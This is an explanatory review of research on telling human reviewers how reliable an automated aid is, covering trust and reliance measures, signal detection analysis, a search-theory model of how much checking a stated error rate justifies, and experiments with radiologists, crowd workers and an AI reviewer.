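# Telling Human Reviewers How Reliable an Automated Aid Is and Why It Errs

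## What reviewers can be told, and how its effect is measured

An automated aid gives a human reviewer an alert, answer, recommendation or finished action to accept or reject. Researchers studied this kind of review in aviation and nuclear power for decades before current AI, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Because no aid is always right, developers and employers often tell reviewers something about how reliable it is or how it goes wrong. This information is a disclosure, whether reviewers get it in training or on the screen as they work. It is supposed to help them accept the aid's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Experimenters have been testing whether it does since about 2000.

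Take a radiologist who reads head CT scans for acute bleeding with the help of a software tool, an example that Gaube and colleagues use. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist makes the diagnosis. Suppose that one scan in ten shows a bleed. With invented figures, the hospital could tell the radiologist any of five things:

- The tool is right on about 94 scans in 100 (an overall accuracy rate).
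- It flags 90 of every 100 bleeds, and also 6 of every 100 clean scans (rates by type of error).
- The flag on this particular scan has a 71% chance of being correct (confidence information).
- The tool learned from scans made at a single hospital, so anything rare at that hospital can mislead it (an error-cause explanation).
- It often misses thin bleeds close to the skull and often flags calcium deposits as blood (a failure pattern).

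### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Much of the early research studied how disclosures affect trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides people's reliance on machines too complex to understand completely. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, still use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an automated agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and it often starts too high. People with no experience of a machine and no data on it commonly assume that it is perfect, according to Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*.

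A reviewer relies on an aid when they act on its output, with or without checking it. Overreliance means accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right (older studies call these misuse and disuse). Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance strictly as behaviour and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. For example, a radiologist with forty scans waiting may accept flags from a tool they think is mediocre.

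*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports that people's reliance on an automated aid shifted slightly with its reliability, while their stated trust did not. Eighty online participants judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, at a ratio of 51 to 49, over six blocks of 50 trials. They answered, saw an automated recommendation, and could then change their answer. For half of them, the recommendations improved from 50% correct in the first block to 100% in the last. For the other half, they worsened from 100% to 50%. Participants rated how far they could trust the system every ten trials, and these ratings did not differ between the groups or change across the blocks. But when participants disagreed with the system, they switched to its answer slightly more often as it improved and slightly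 less often as it got worse. The two groups' trends differed significantly from each other, though neither was significant on its own. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have concluded that the change in reliability had no effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement even when contrary and better information is available. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which the reviewer follows the aid without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the reviewer follows the aid despite knowing of that evidence. To counter the weak form, a disclosure has to get a radiologist, for example, to look at the scan properly. In the strong form, the radiologist has already seen the contrary evidence, so the disclosure has to get them to trust it over the aid's recommendation.

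An automated aid's suggestions can greatly affect reviewers' accuracy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy, so these gaps overstate the harm done by wrong ones. The ten correct suggestions at the start amounted to a false disclosure that the product was perfectly reliable.

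The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. This requirement is in effect based on the assumption that telling people about the bias will reduce it.

### What the aid gets right and what the reviewer gets right

A detection aid such as the CT tool can be right in two ways and wrong in two. The names for the four outcomes come from signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions that people or instruments make on noisy evidence, which Wixted (2026) sets out in *Signal Detection Theory*. With the invented rates from above, 1,000 scans divide up like this:

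| | Tool flags the scan | Tool does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed present (100 scans) | Hit: 90 | Miss: 10 |
| No bleed (900 scans) | False alarm: 54 | Correct rejection: 846 |

The tool's hit rate is 90%, and it is right on 936 scans in all. Its predictive value, the chance that a given flag is correct, differs from both figures because it also depends on how common bleeds are.

The radiologist then has to do something with each of these outputs, and that gives a second set of four outcomes, which apply to any kind of aid:

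| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Error caught |

An unflagged scan is also an output. If the radiologist acts on a false alarm without verifying it, Romeo and Conti would class the mistake as an error of commission. If the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist passes the scan as clean, that is an error of omission. Both are overreliance, but they feel quite different to the radiologist, since a missing flag gives no recommendation to weigh or resist. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, uses the term "AI omission trust" for treating a missing alert as positive evidence that the patient is safe. The more a clinician trusts a tool to catch everything, it reasons, the more reassuring the absence of an alert becomes. The construct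 is a theoretical proposal, but the logic is hard to fault.

### Rejecting more, or rejecting better

Signal detection theory applies to the reviewer's decisions as well as the aid's. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed treating the search for an AI system's errors as a detection task and measuring two properties of the people doing it. Discrimination is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Acceptance tendency is how readily they accept outputs in general, right or wrong, given the same evidence. A disclosure can change either property, and its value depends almost entirely on which one it changes.

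Suppose an aid produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong. A reviewer who knows nothing about its reliability accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones. The employer then announces that the aid errs one time in five. One reviewer might start rejecting more outputs of both kinds, while another might manage to reject more of only the wrong ones.

| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
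|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disclosure | 72 | 8 | 80 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Rejects more of everything | 56 | 14 | 70 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Rejects more of the wrong ones only | 72 | 14 | 86 | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The last two columns are the standard measures. H is the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs they accept. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the acceptance tendency is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The reviewer leans towards accepting if c is negative and towards rejecting if it is positive.

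With either response, the reviewer catches 14 errors, compared with 8 for the uninformed reviewer. But the reviewer who rejects more of everything also rejects 16 good outputs in catching the six extra errors, and so makes fewer correct decisions than someone who accepted all 100 outputs unread. This reviewer's d′ barely changes, because they have become stricter without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

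Making reviewers stricter can still be sensible. Catching six more errors while rejecting 16 more good outputs is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a needless rejection, and a missed brain bleed does far more harm than a second look at a clean scan. When an aid is more accurate than the people it advises, though, they usually do better by accepting more of its outputs, as Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond AI advice* with a model built on the same two measures.

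The radiologist's five disclosures differ in how much they could help identify doubtful outputs. An overall accuracy rate is the same for every scan, so it gives the radiologist a reason to accept more or fewer outputs but doesn't show which ones to accept. It could improve discrimination only indirectly, by prompting the radiologist to check more scans and so find errors they could already recognise. Rates by type of error at least separate flagged scans from unflagged ones. Confidence information and failure patterns differ from scan to scan, so they could in principle identify doubtful outputs. An explanation of why the aid errs could do that only if the radiologist can work out from the cause which scans it affects.

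Reviewers have plenty of room to improve in how they use AI advice, but it would be a mistake to assume that every group starts out too trusting. Berger and colleagues pooled about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people from ten datasets, which covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, fake reviews and other tasks. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's own answer and the advice was right, people adopted it 34% of the time. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time and followed the bad advice the other 20%. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which is a weak ability to tell good advice from bad, and a c of roughly 0.6, which is a marked reluctance to take any advice. The mammogram readers erred in the opposite direction and took advice too readily, which may be partly because they had just seen ten flawless suggestions in a row.

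### What the common measures miss

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight the share of decisions that agreed with the AI, and eight the share in which people switched to its answer. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance. This imbalance is worrying because measuring overreliance alone can hide differences between reviewers. In the worked example, both informed reviewers cut their acceptance of wrong outputs from 60% to 30%, so an experimenter who reported only overreliance would score their responses as equally successful. Distinguishing them requires reporting how often each reviewer accepted right outputs as well as wrong ones.

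Agreement with the aid has a more basic flaw as a measure of reliance, because a radiologist who would have seen the bleed anyway agrees with the flag without relying on it. The usual definition of overreliance has the same flaw. If a radiologist overlooks a faint bleed, then sees that the tool has not flagged the scan either and signs it off, what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view counts this as overreliance, although the tool may have changed nothing. The newer alternative is to record the reviewer's own answer first and count only the cases where it conflicts with the aid's. It measures how often reviewers who were wrong switch to the aid's right answer, and how often reviewers who were right keep their answer when the aid is wrong. Twenty of the 22 experiments used such a two-step procedure. Its drawback is that reviewers at work seldom write down an answer before they look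 at the aid's.

Trust questionnaires don't capture how people behave, as the coloured squares showed, and they can fail to do so even when they include questions about behaviour. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 users in South Korea. People who trusted an AI system more also felt that their trust was better calibrated, and people who felt well calibrated reported relying on the system more. These were all users' own estimates, so someone who trusted a bad system completely, and was sure they were right to, would fit the pattern. Rehman acknowledges this and does not claim that anyone's reliance was appropriate.

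Accuracy mixes discrimination with acceptance tendency, even though it is what everybody wants in the end. Wixted gives the example of two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly identifies 16% of the new ones as old, for a score of 84%. The other says yes much more freely, to 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones, and scores 74%. Their discrimination is practically identical, with a d′ of about 2.0 for both.

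Team accuracy is most misleading as a measure of reviewing when the reviewer could not have solved the case alone. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. If such people accept more of the AI's answers after being told how accurate it is, the team's accuracy will climb towards 87%, even if they cannot catch any of its mistakes. That helps whoever needs the answers, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the disclosure made anyone a better reviewer. Comparing the team with the aid working alone helps, because a reviewer who adds nothing cannot push the team above the aid. The problem is probably common, since 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their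 expertise.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that the usual definitions of overreliance and underreliance can contradict each other. A team often does better than the human alone but worse than the aid alone, which suggests underreliance. Yet experimenters who sort the team's mistakes find that most came from accepting wrong outputs, which is overreliance by definition. Guo and colleagues instead compare the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The reliance loss is how much the ideal decision-maker would lose if forced to side with the aid exactly as often as the reviewer did when the reviewer and the aid disagreed. The discrimination loss is the reviewer's further shortfall, which comes from siding with the aid the same number of times but on the wrong cases. They measure both losses in payoffs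 because the level of reliance does not always matter. For example, every level does equally badly if neither the human nor the aid has any information about the answer.

All of these measures assume that an output is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that text from a large language model is often neither. It can be fluent and factually accurate but still have a gap in its logic, and a user may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and adopt the framing of both. For such text, they suggest planting known errors in the output and recording whether people verify it, for instance by opening the sources.

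## How much checking a stated error rate justifies

Suppose a reviewer hears that an aid is wrong one time in ten, and then starts checking its output less. The reviewer may be right to cut back, even if the disclosure seems to have backfired, because they may have been checking more than a 10% error rate justifies. To judge the experiments, we therefore need a standard for how much a sensible reviewer would check, given the stated error rate.

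Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives such a standard from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. Koopman worked out how to divide limited search effort among the places where a target might be. Lijo treats checking as the simplest case, with one place to search and a target (the error) that may not be there.

### The break-even error rate

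The model has four quantities, and it counts all costs in minutes:

- q is the aid's error rate, the chance that a given output contains an error.
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- c is the time that someone loses downstream if the error gets through.

A reviewer who checks for V minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), so each additional minute adds less to the chance of finding it than the minute before. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen.

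At the start, a minute of checking has a chance of roughly q/κ of turning up an error, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is worth starting only if the expected saving, q(c − R)/κ, is more than the one minute it costs. The two are equal at the break-even error rate:

q† = κ / (c − R)

If the aid errs less often than this, the best checking time is zero. If it errs more often, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking saves only one minute, which happens after

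V* = κ ln(q / q†)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an error that gets through takes ten hours to unwind. The break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the aid errs 10% of the time, the reviewer should check each output for 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12.3 minutes. The same formula gives these results for other aids:

| Aid's error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Outputs that still contain an error |
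|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% |

The last column shows that, above the break-even rate, the share of errors that get through doesn't depend on how good the aid is, because a reviewer with a worse aid checks for just long enough to make up the difference. A better aid only saves the reviewer time, until it is so good that it needs no checking. Reviewers who ignored the stated rates and always checked for the same time would let through fifteen times as many errors from the 30% aid as from the 2% aid.

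Lijo assumes that an output has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer decides on a checking time in advance and sticks to it. The exact formulas depend on these assumptions and on the shape of the search curve. If the reviewer stops at the first error found, for example, the share that gets through falls from 0.84% to 0.60% as the aid's error rate rises from 2% to 30%, instead of staying constant. The direction of the main effect depends less on these assumptions. For any search curve, a reviewer who believes the error rate is lower checks for the same time or less and lets through as many errors or more.

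Two other assumptions matter more for disclosures. One is that the reviewer never mistakes a right output for a wrong one. In this model, checking takes time but always makes the reviewer better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so the model cannot represent a reviewer who merely grows suspicious and rejects good work. It is therefore a standard for how much effort to put into checking, and is of little use for assessing a reviewer's judgement.

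The other assumption is that the reviewer counts all the time later lost to a missed error, including other people's. Reviewers often lose only a little of that time themselves. Suppose a missed error loses the firm 600 minutes but the reviewer only 60. The reviewer's own break-even rate is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. If truthfully told that the aid errs 10% of the time, this reviewer would have no selfish reason to check anything.

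### Why understating the rate costs more

Suppose the aid errs 10% of the time but the employer says 2%. A reviewer who believes the employer checks each output for 4.3 minutes instead of 12.3, and errors get through in about 4.2% of outputs instead of 0.85%. This saves eight minutes of checking per output and a little time on repairs, but the extra errors take up about 20 minutes downstream, so the net loss is about 12 minutes per output.

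If the employer instead says 50%, which is too high by the same factor of five, the reviewer checks for 20.4 minutes, eight minutes too many. Errors then get through in only 0.17% of outputs, which makes up for about half of the extra time, so the net loss is about 4 minutes.

A reviewer who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per output, as long as the believed rate is still above break-even. Understating the rate causes a larger loss than overstating it by the same factor, because checking time varies with the logarithm of the believed rate, while missed errors vary inversely with the believed rate itself. Each time the employer halves the stated rate, the reviewer spends 3.5 fewer minutes checking and twice as many errors get through. Each doubling adds 3.5 minutes of checking, which at worst are wasted. For a tenfold mistake, Lijo puts the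 loss at 6.7κ minutes for understating the rate and 1.4κ for overstating it.

The advice to err on the side of pessimism is probably sound where a missed error does great harm. But the calculation makes pessimism look better than it is, because it leaves out the correct outputs that an alarmed reviewer rejects.

Employers also have a reason not to notice when the stated error rate is too low. The misinformed reviewer spends eight minutes less on each output, which looks like an improvement to anyone who measures only working time.

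### The same rate can raise or lower checking

Learning an aid's true error rate makes reviewers check less if they had expected a higher one. For example, two reviewers might learn that an aid errs 10% of the time. The first had expected 30% and was checking each output for 17.8 minutes. This reviewer now checks for 12.3 minutes, and the share of outputs with an uncaught error rises from 0.28% to 0.85%. By Lijo's standard this is an improvement, because the time saved outweighs the harm from the extra errors by the equivalent of about two minutes per output. The second reviewer had expected 1% and was checking for less than a minute. This reviewer also moves to 12.3 minutes, and the share of outputs with an uncaught error falls from 8.5% to 0.85%.

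Whether stating an error rate makes people check more or less depends on how reliable they thought the aid was beforehand, and people new to an aid often expect too much of it. An experiment that finds more overreliance after a disclosure does not by itself show that the disclosure did harm. The experimenter also needs to know what the participants expected, or at least how serious their mistakes are compared with the time they spend checking.

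Researchers who study how people monitor automated processes ran into the same difficulty with complacency. Calling an operator complacent means that they looked at the automation too seldom, which requires knowing how often they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable divided their attention inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency would presumably have made them less efficient.

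In that model, the best way for operators to divide their attention did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This differs from Lijo's result, and it means a truthful reliability figure should not have changed how operators monitored. Lijo's formula suits a reviewer who gets separate finished outputs and can spend as long as they like on each, but it should not be applied to someone who watches a continuous process while doing other work.

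### How much to check, but not what

An overall error rate is the same for every output, so it can only justify spending the same time checking each one. Suppose the aid with the 10% error rate handles two equally common kinds of case, and errs on 19.5% of one kind and 0.5% of the other. A reviewer who knows only the overall rate spends 12.3 minutes on each output. A reviewer who knows both rates spends 15.7 minutes on each output of the first kind and none on the second, for an average of 7.8 minutes, which is more than a third less. The share of outputs with an uncaught error also falls, from 0.85% to 0.67%. No single overall rate could justify a checking time that reduces both.

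*Queue & AI* (2026) models offices in which AI drafts pile up for human review. In the model, the reviewer sees some signal about each draft, estimates the risk that it contains an error, and checks it only if the risk is high enough. An overall error rate can set the starting point for that estimate, but the signal about each draft has to come from another source.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether someone can trace its citations, rather than how accurate it is, because these determine how much work the review takes. Lijo's formula supports this emphasis on quick checking. If good citations halved κ to 2.5 minutes, a reviewer of the 10% aid would need only 7.9 minutes, and the errors that get through would halve to 0.42%. Improving the aid from a 10% to a 2% error rate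 would save more time, but just as many errors would get through as before.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, for which an experimenter can set both the true error rate and the stated one. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked a short financial brief with nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for each of three companies. The figures came from quarterly reports filed after the AI models' training data ended. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the briefs, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them, such as a number from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered all the figures.

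In the reviewer's prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and each error that reached the client counted as a loss of 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check of nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes, and it was worth doing if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

In 120 reviews, the prompt gave the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase in the formula. It made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, where a full check and no check were almost equally good, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always did. Checking all or nothing would be the best policy if partial checks were useless, but a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors and three caught about half. Still, the reviewer lost little by this policy,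 at most about four minutes per draft.

Lijo then had the reviewer check 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, once with the true rate in the prompt and once with a stated rate of 3%. With the true rate, the reviewer did some checking on every draft, and no wrong figure reached the client. With the false rate, the reviewer looked nothing up for 29 of the 40 drafts, and a wrong figure reached the client in nine of the 12 briefs that contained an error, or 22.5% of all briefs. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes downstream.

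The damage came entirely from the reviewer checking less. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, even if the prompt had described the drafter as reliable. A third version of the prompt gave the 3% rate but added that the reviewer should treat claims about track records as unverified. This warning did little good. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing, and errors got through in 17.5% of briefs.

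These results are less general than they may sound. Stated rates of 3% and 30% lie on opposite sides of the 4.5% break-even point, so the false rate reversed the answer to the calculation in the prompt. Had the prompt said 10% instead of 3%, the reviewer would probably have checked everything and missed nothing, although the figure would still have been badly wrong. The experiment also could not test the prediction of a constant share of missed errors, because nine lookups always found the error. Lijo states that the experiment shows nothing directly about people. It tested one AI model on one task, with the costs written into its instructions, and human reviewers are seldom told the costs.

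### Whether people weigh checking against the stakes

The best evidence that people make a similar trade-off comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers withheld this figure to hold trust steady while they varied the effort and benefits of checking. Participants could get a rough idea of the AI's quality from practice mazes with feedback.

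Overreliance rose when checking was harder. People accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's proposed path was highlighted, which let them see where it went through a wall. Listing the path's turns in writing did not help, presumably because following the list was about as tedious as solving the maze. When the display coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

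In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The higher bonus also led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

These findings fit two of the quantities in Lijo's formula. Harder mazes raise κ, and a bigger bonus raises c, at least for the person checking. The findings don't cover the error rate, which is the quantity a disclosure changes, because the AI's error rate was always 20% and nobody announced it. The stakes were also tiny, and the participants were crowd workers. So Vasconcelos and colleagues give good reason to think that people respond to the effort and value of checking, but we cannot infer from this that they would respond sensibly to a stated error rate.

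Older work on alarms gives some reason for doubt. If an operator cannot check an alarm at all, a stated reliability can only justify following every alarm or none, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe earlier experiments by Bliss and colleagues in which only about 10% of people followed all or none. Most matched probabilities instead, following about 80% of alarms if 80% were true. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, following every alarm in that case gives the right response 80% of the time, while following a random 80% of them gives it only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

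Being able to check alarms seems to make people respond to them more sensibly. Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people who responded to an alarm system while doing other tasks. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. When participants could not verify alarms and half or fewer were true, most of them ignored a significant number. They ignored far fewer when they could check an alarm against other data, even though checking took time away from another task. This held even when the researchers made checking more laborious, which seems to conflict with the maze results. Perhaps the extra work was still small compared with the value of knowing whether an alarm was true. Adding another task did change participants' behaviour.

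Professionals using an aid can also work faster but make more errors, as Lijo's model implies for people who trust an aid too much. Lijo re-analyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% got it right. The consultants with GPT-4 may have overestimated it, or known its limits and not cared much about an experimental exercise. As Lijo points out, the published data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment that told some participants the model's error rate on the task could.

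### Reviewers under time pressure

The theory can partly answer the objection that busy reviewers just get through their queue and don't optimise anything, because a queue means that each minute of checking delays other work. In *Queue & AI*, the risk at which checking becomes worthwhile rises as reviewer time becomes scarcer, and falls as missed errors do more harm. In Lijo's terms, suppose each minute a reviewer spends on checking or repairs counts as three, because other work is waiting. The break-even rate then rises from 0.85% to 2.6%. For an aid that errs 10% of the time, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 6.7, and three times as many errors get through. A reviewer who checks less for this reason is responding correctly to understaffing, and a more accurate disclosure would not change that.

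But time pressure also changes behaviour in ways that are harder to defend as optimal. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had people prescribe medicines to fictional aliens by working through a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some of them saw two countdowns on the screen, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. Among people who saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, those with the countdowns accepted significantly more of its wrong or inferior recommendations.

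The session was equally long for both groups, and nothing happened to people who overran the 60 seconds. So unless people took the countdown as an instruction, it made them check less without adding any downside to spending a minute on checking.

In the first experiment, with 159 people, some five-minute blocks had countdowns and others did not. Overreliance on recommendations shown with the question was 51% in blocks without countdowns and 56% in blocks with them, not a significant difference. One likely reason is that people kept working at the faster pace after a block with countdowns ended. Reviewers who reconsidered in each block how much checking was worthwhile would have slowed down again.

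Some people also consistently overrelied more than others. In both experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would overrely in the second half of the session from who had overrelied in the first. An employer who announces a single error rate to a whole team will therefore reach some people who already check too much for that rate and some who check too little.

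## Stating one overall accuracy rate

The simplest disclosure is a single figure for how often the aid is right, and its effect depends partly on what reviewers expected beforehand.

### What people expect before they use an aid

Much of the early evidence comes from a task in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how students viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained a soldier. An automated aid called a contrast detector scanned each slide for contrasts that suggested a human being, then reported the soldier as "present" or "absent".

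In one experiment, the students predicted how many mistakes their aid would make in 200 slides. Half of them expected to get the detector's answers, and half expected those of a previous participant. All they knew about the aid's reliability was that it was not perfect. On average, they predicted 14 errors for the detector and 46 for the person, which amounts to accuracy rates of 93% and 77% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

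Such high expectations can turn into excessive doubt once the aid starts making mistakes. *The perceived utility of human and automated aids in a visual detection task*, by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), reports three experiments with nearly 275 students. In questionnaires the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but in practice they were more likely to underrely on the automated ones. The researchers attribute this to a "perfect automation" schema, a belief that machines do not make mistakes, which makes people judge them harshly when they do. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites work by Chen, Wiegmann and others in which people underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was, and suggests the same explanation.

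This may be why learning an aid's error count can improve people's opinion of it. In the 2002 experiments, half of the students learned after 200 slides how many errors their aid had made. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) reports that these students rated the aid more favourably than the others did, whether it was a machine or a person. Presumably the others remembered the aid's mistakes better than its successes. Similarly, people who have heard several false alarms start to ignore real ones, and Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this effect.

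### Comparing the aid with oneself

Reviewers who know that the aid is good may still believe that their own judgment is better. In some of the soldier experiments, students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count on ten randomly chosen slides, with each correct answer earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Of the students who had just learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

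Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing its reliability with their own, which they tend to overestimate. An accuracy rate for the aid gives them only one side of this comparison. A radiologist who hears that a tool is 94% accurate has little reason to defer to it if they believe they are 97% accurate. In a later experiment, feedback showing that the detector had outperformed the students reduced underreliance.

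Some of the students' reasons had nothing to do with accuracy, though. Of those with an automated aid, 17% mentioned an obligation to rely on themselves, as did 44% of those with a human aid. One student wrote that being paid for their own performance seemed fairer, a view that no accuracy rate would have changed. Choosing whose answers earn the coupons also differs from reliance at work, where reviewers accept or reject one output at a time and seldom feel that they are competing with the aid.

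### Does the stated number change what people do?

In another version of the soldier task, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own. Each group was told that the detector was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. The students' estimated probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. We should expect such a gap from anyone who takes a useful aid seriously, though Dzindolet and colleagues treat it as a sign of overreliance. A student who copied a 90% accurate detector every time would have the largest possible gap and still be right on 90% of slides. It is stranger that the pattern was the same whichever accuracy rate the students had heard, since they should have relied much more on the 90% detector than on the 60% one. The researchers suspected that the students were told the rate too early, and that continual feedback might have made reliability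 matter.

A much larger set of experiments did find an effect. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers read about the pair and made a prediction, then saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their own. Each model prediction came with a reminder of the model's stated accuracy. After 20 of the 40 cases, the workers saw how accurate they and the model had been so far.

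| Experiment | People | Stated accuracy | Accuracy in the first 20 cases | Did the stated rate affect how often people followed the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes before feedback, and less so after it |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Yes before feedback; after it, only if they had seen 100% |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes after feedback, at each observed accuracy |

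In the first experiment, every group saw the same predictions, so only the stated rate could have made one group follow the model more than another. The effect was modest. The stated rate explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the feedback screen, and 1.4% afterwards. People who were told 90% or 95% followed the model more than the rest, while those who were told no rate behaved much like those who were told 60% or 70%. Evidently people don't expect near-perfection from software on every task, and it is easier to believe that software can find a soldier in a photograph than that it can predict who will be attracted to whom.

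All ten groups in the first experiment agreed with the model more often after seeing the feedback screen, even people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it get only 80%. If they had been comparing its performance with the stated rate, they should have trusted it less. But only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched the model's accuracy themselves, so nearly everyone saw that the model had done better than they had. Yin and colleagues conclude that people mostly compared the model's performance with their own, as the soldier experiments suggest. One group did not fit this explanation. People who read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 55% did not follow it significantly more afterwards, even if they had done worse than 55% themselves.

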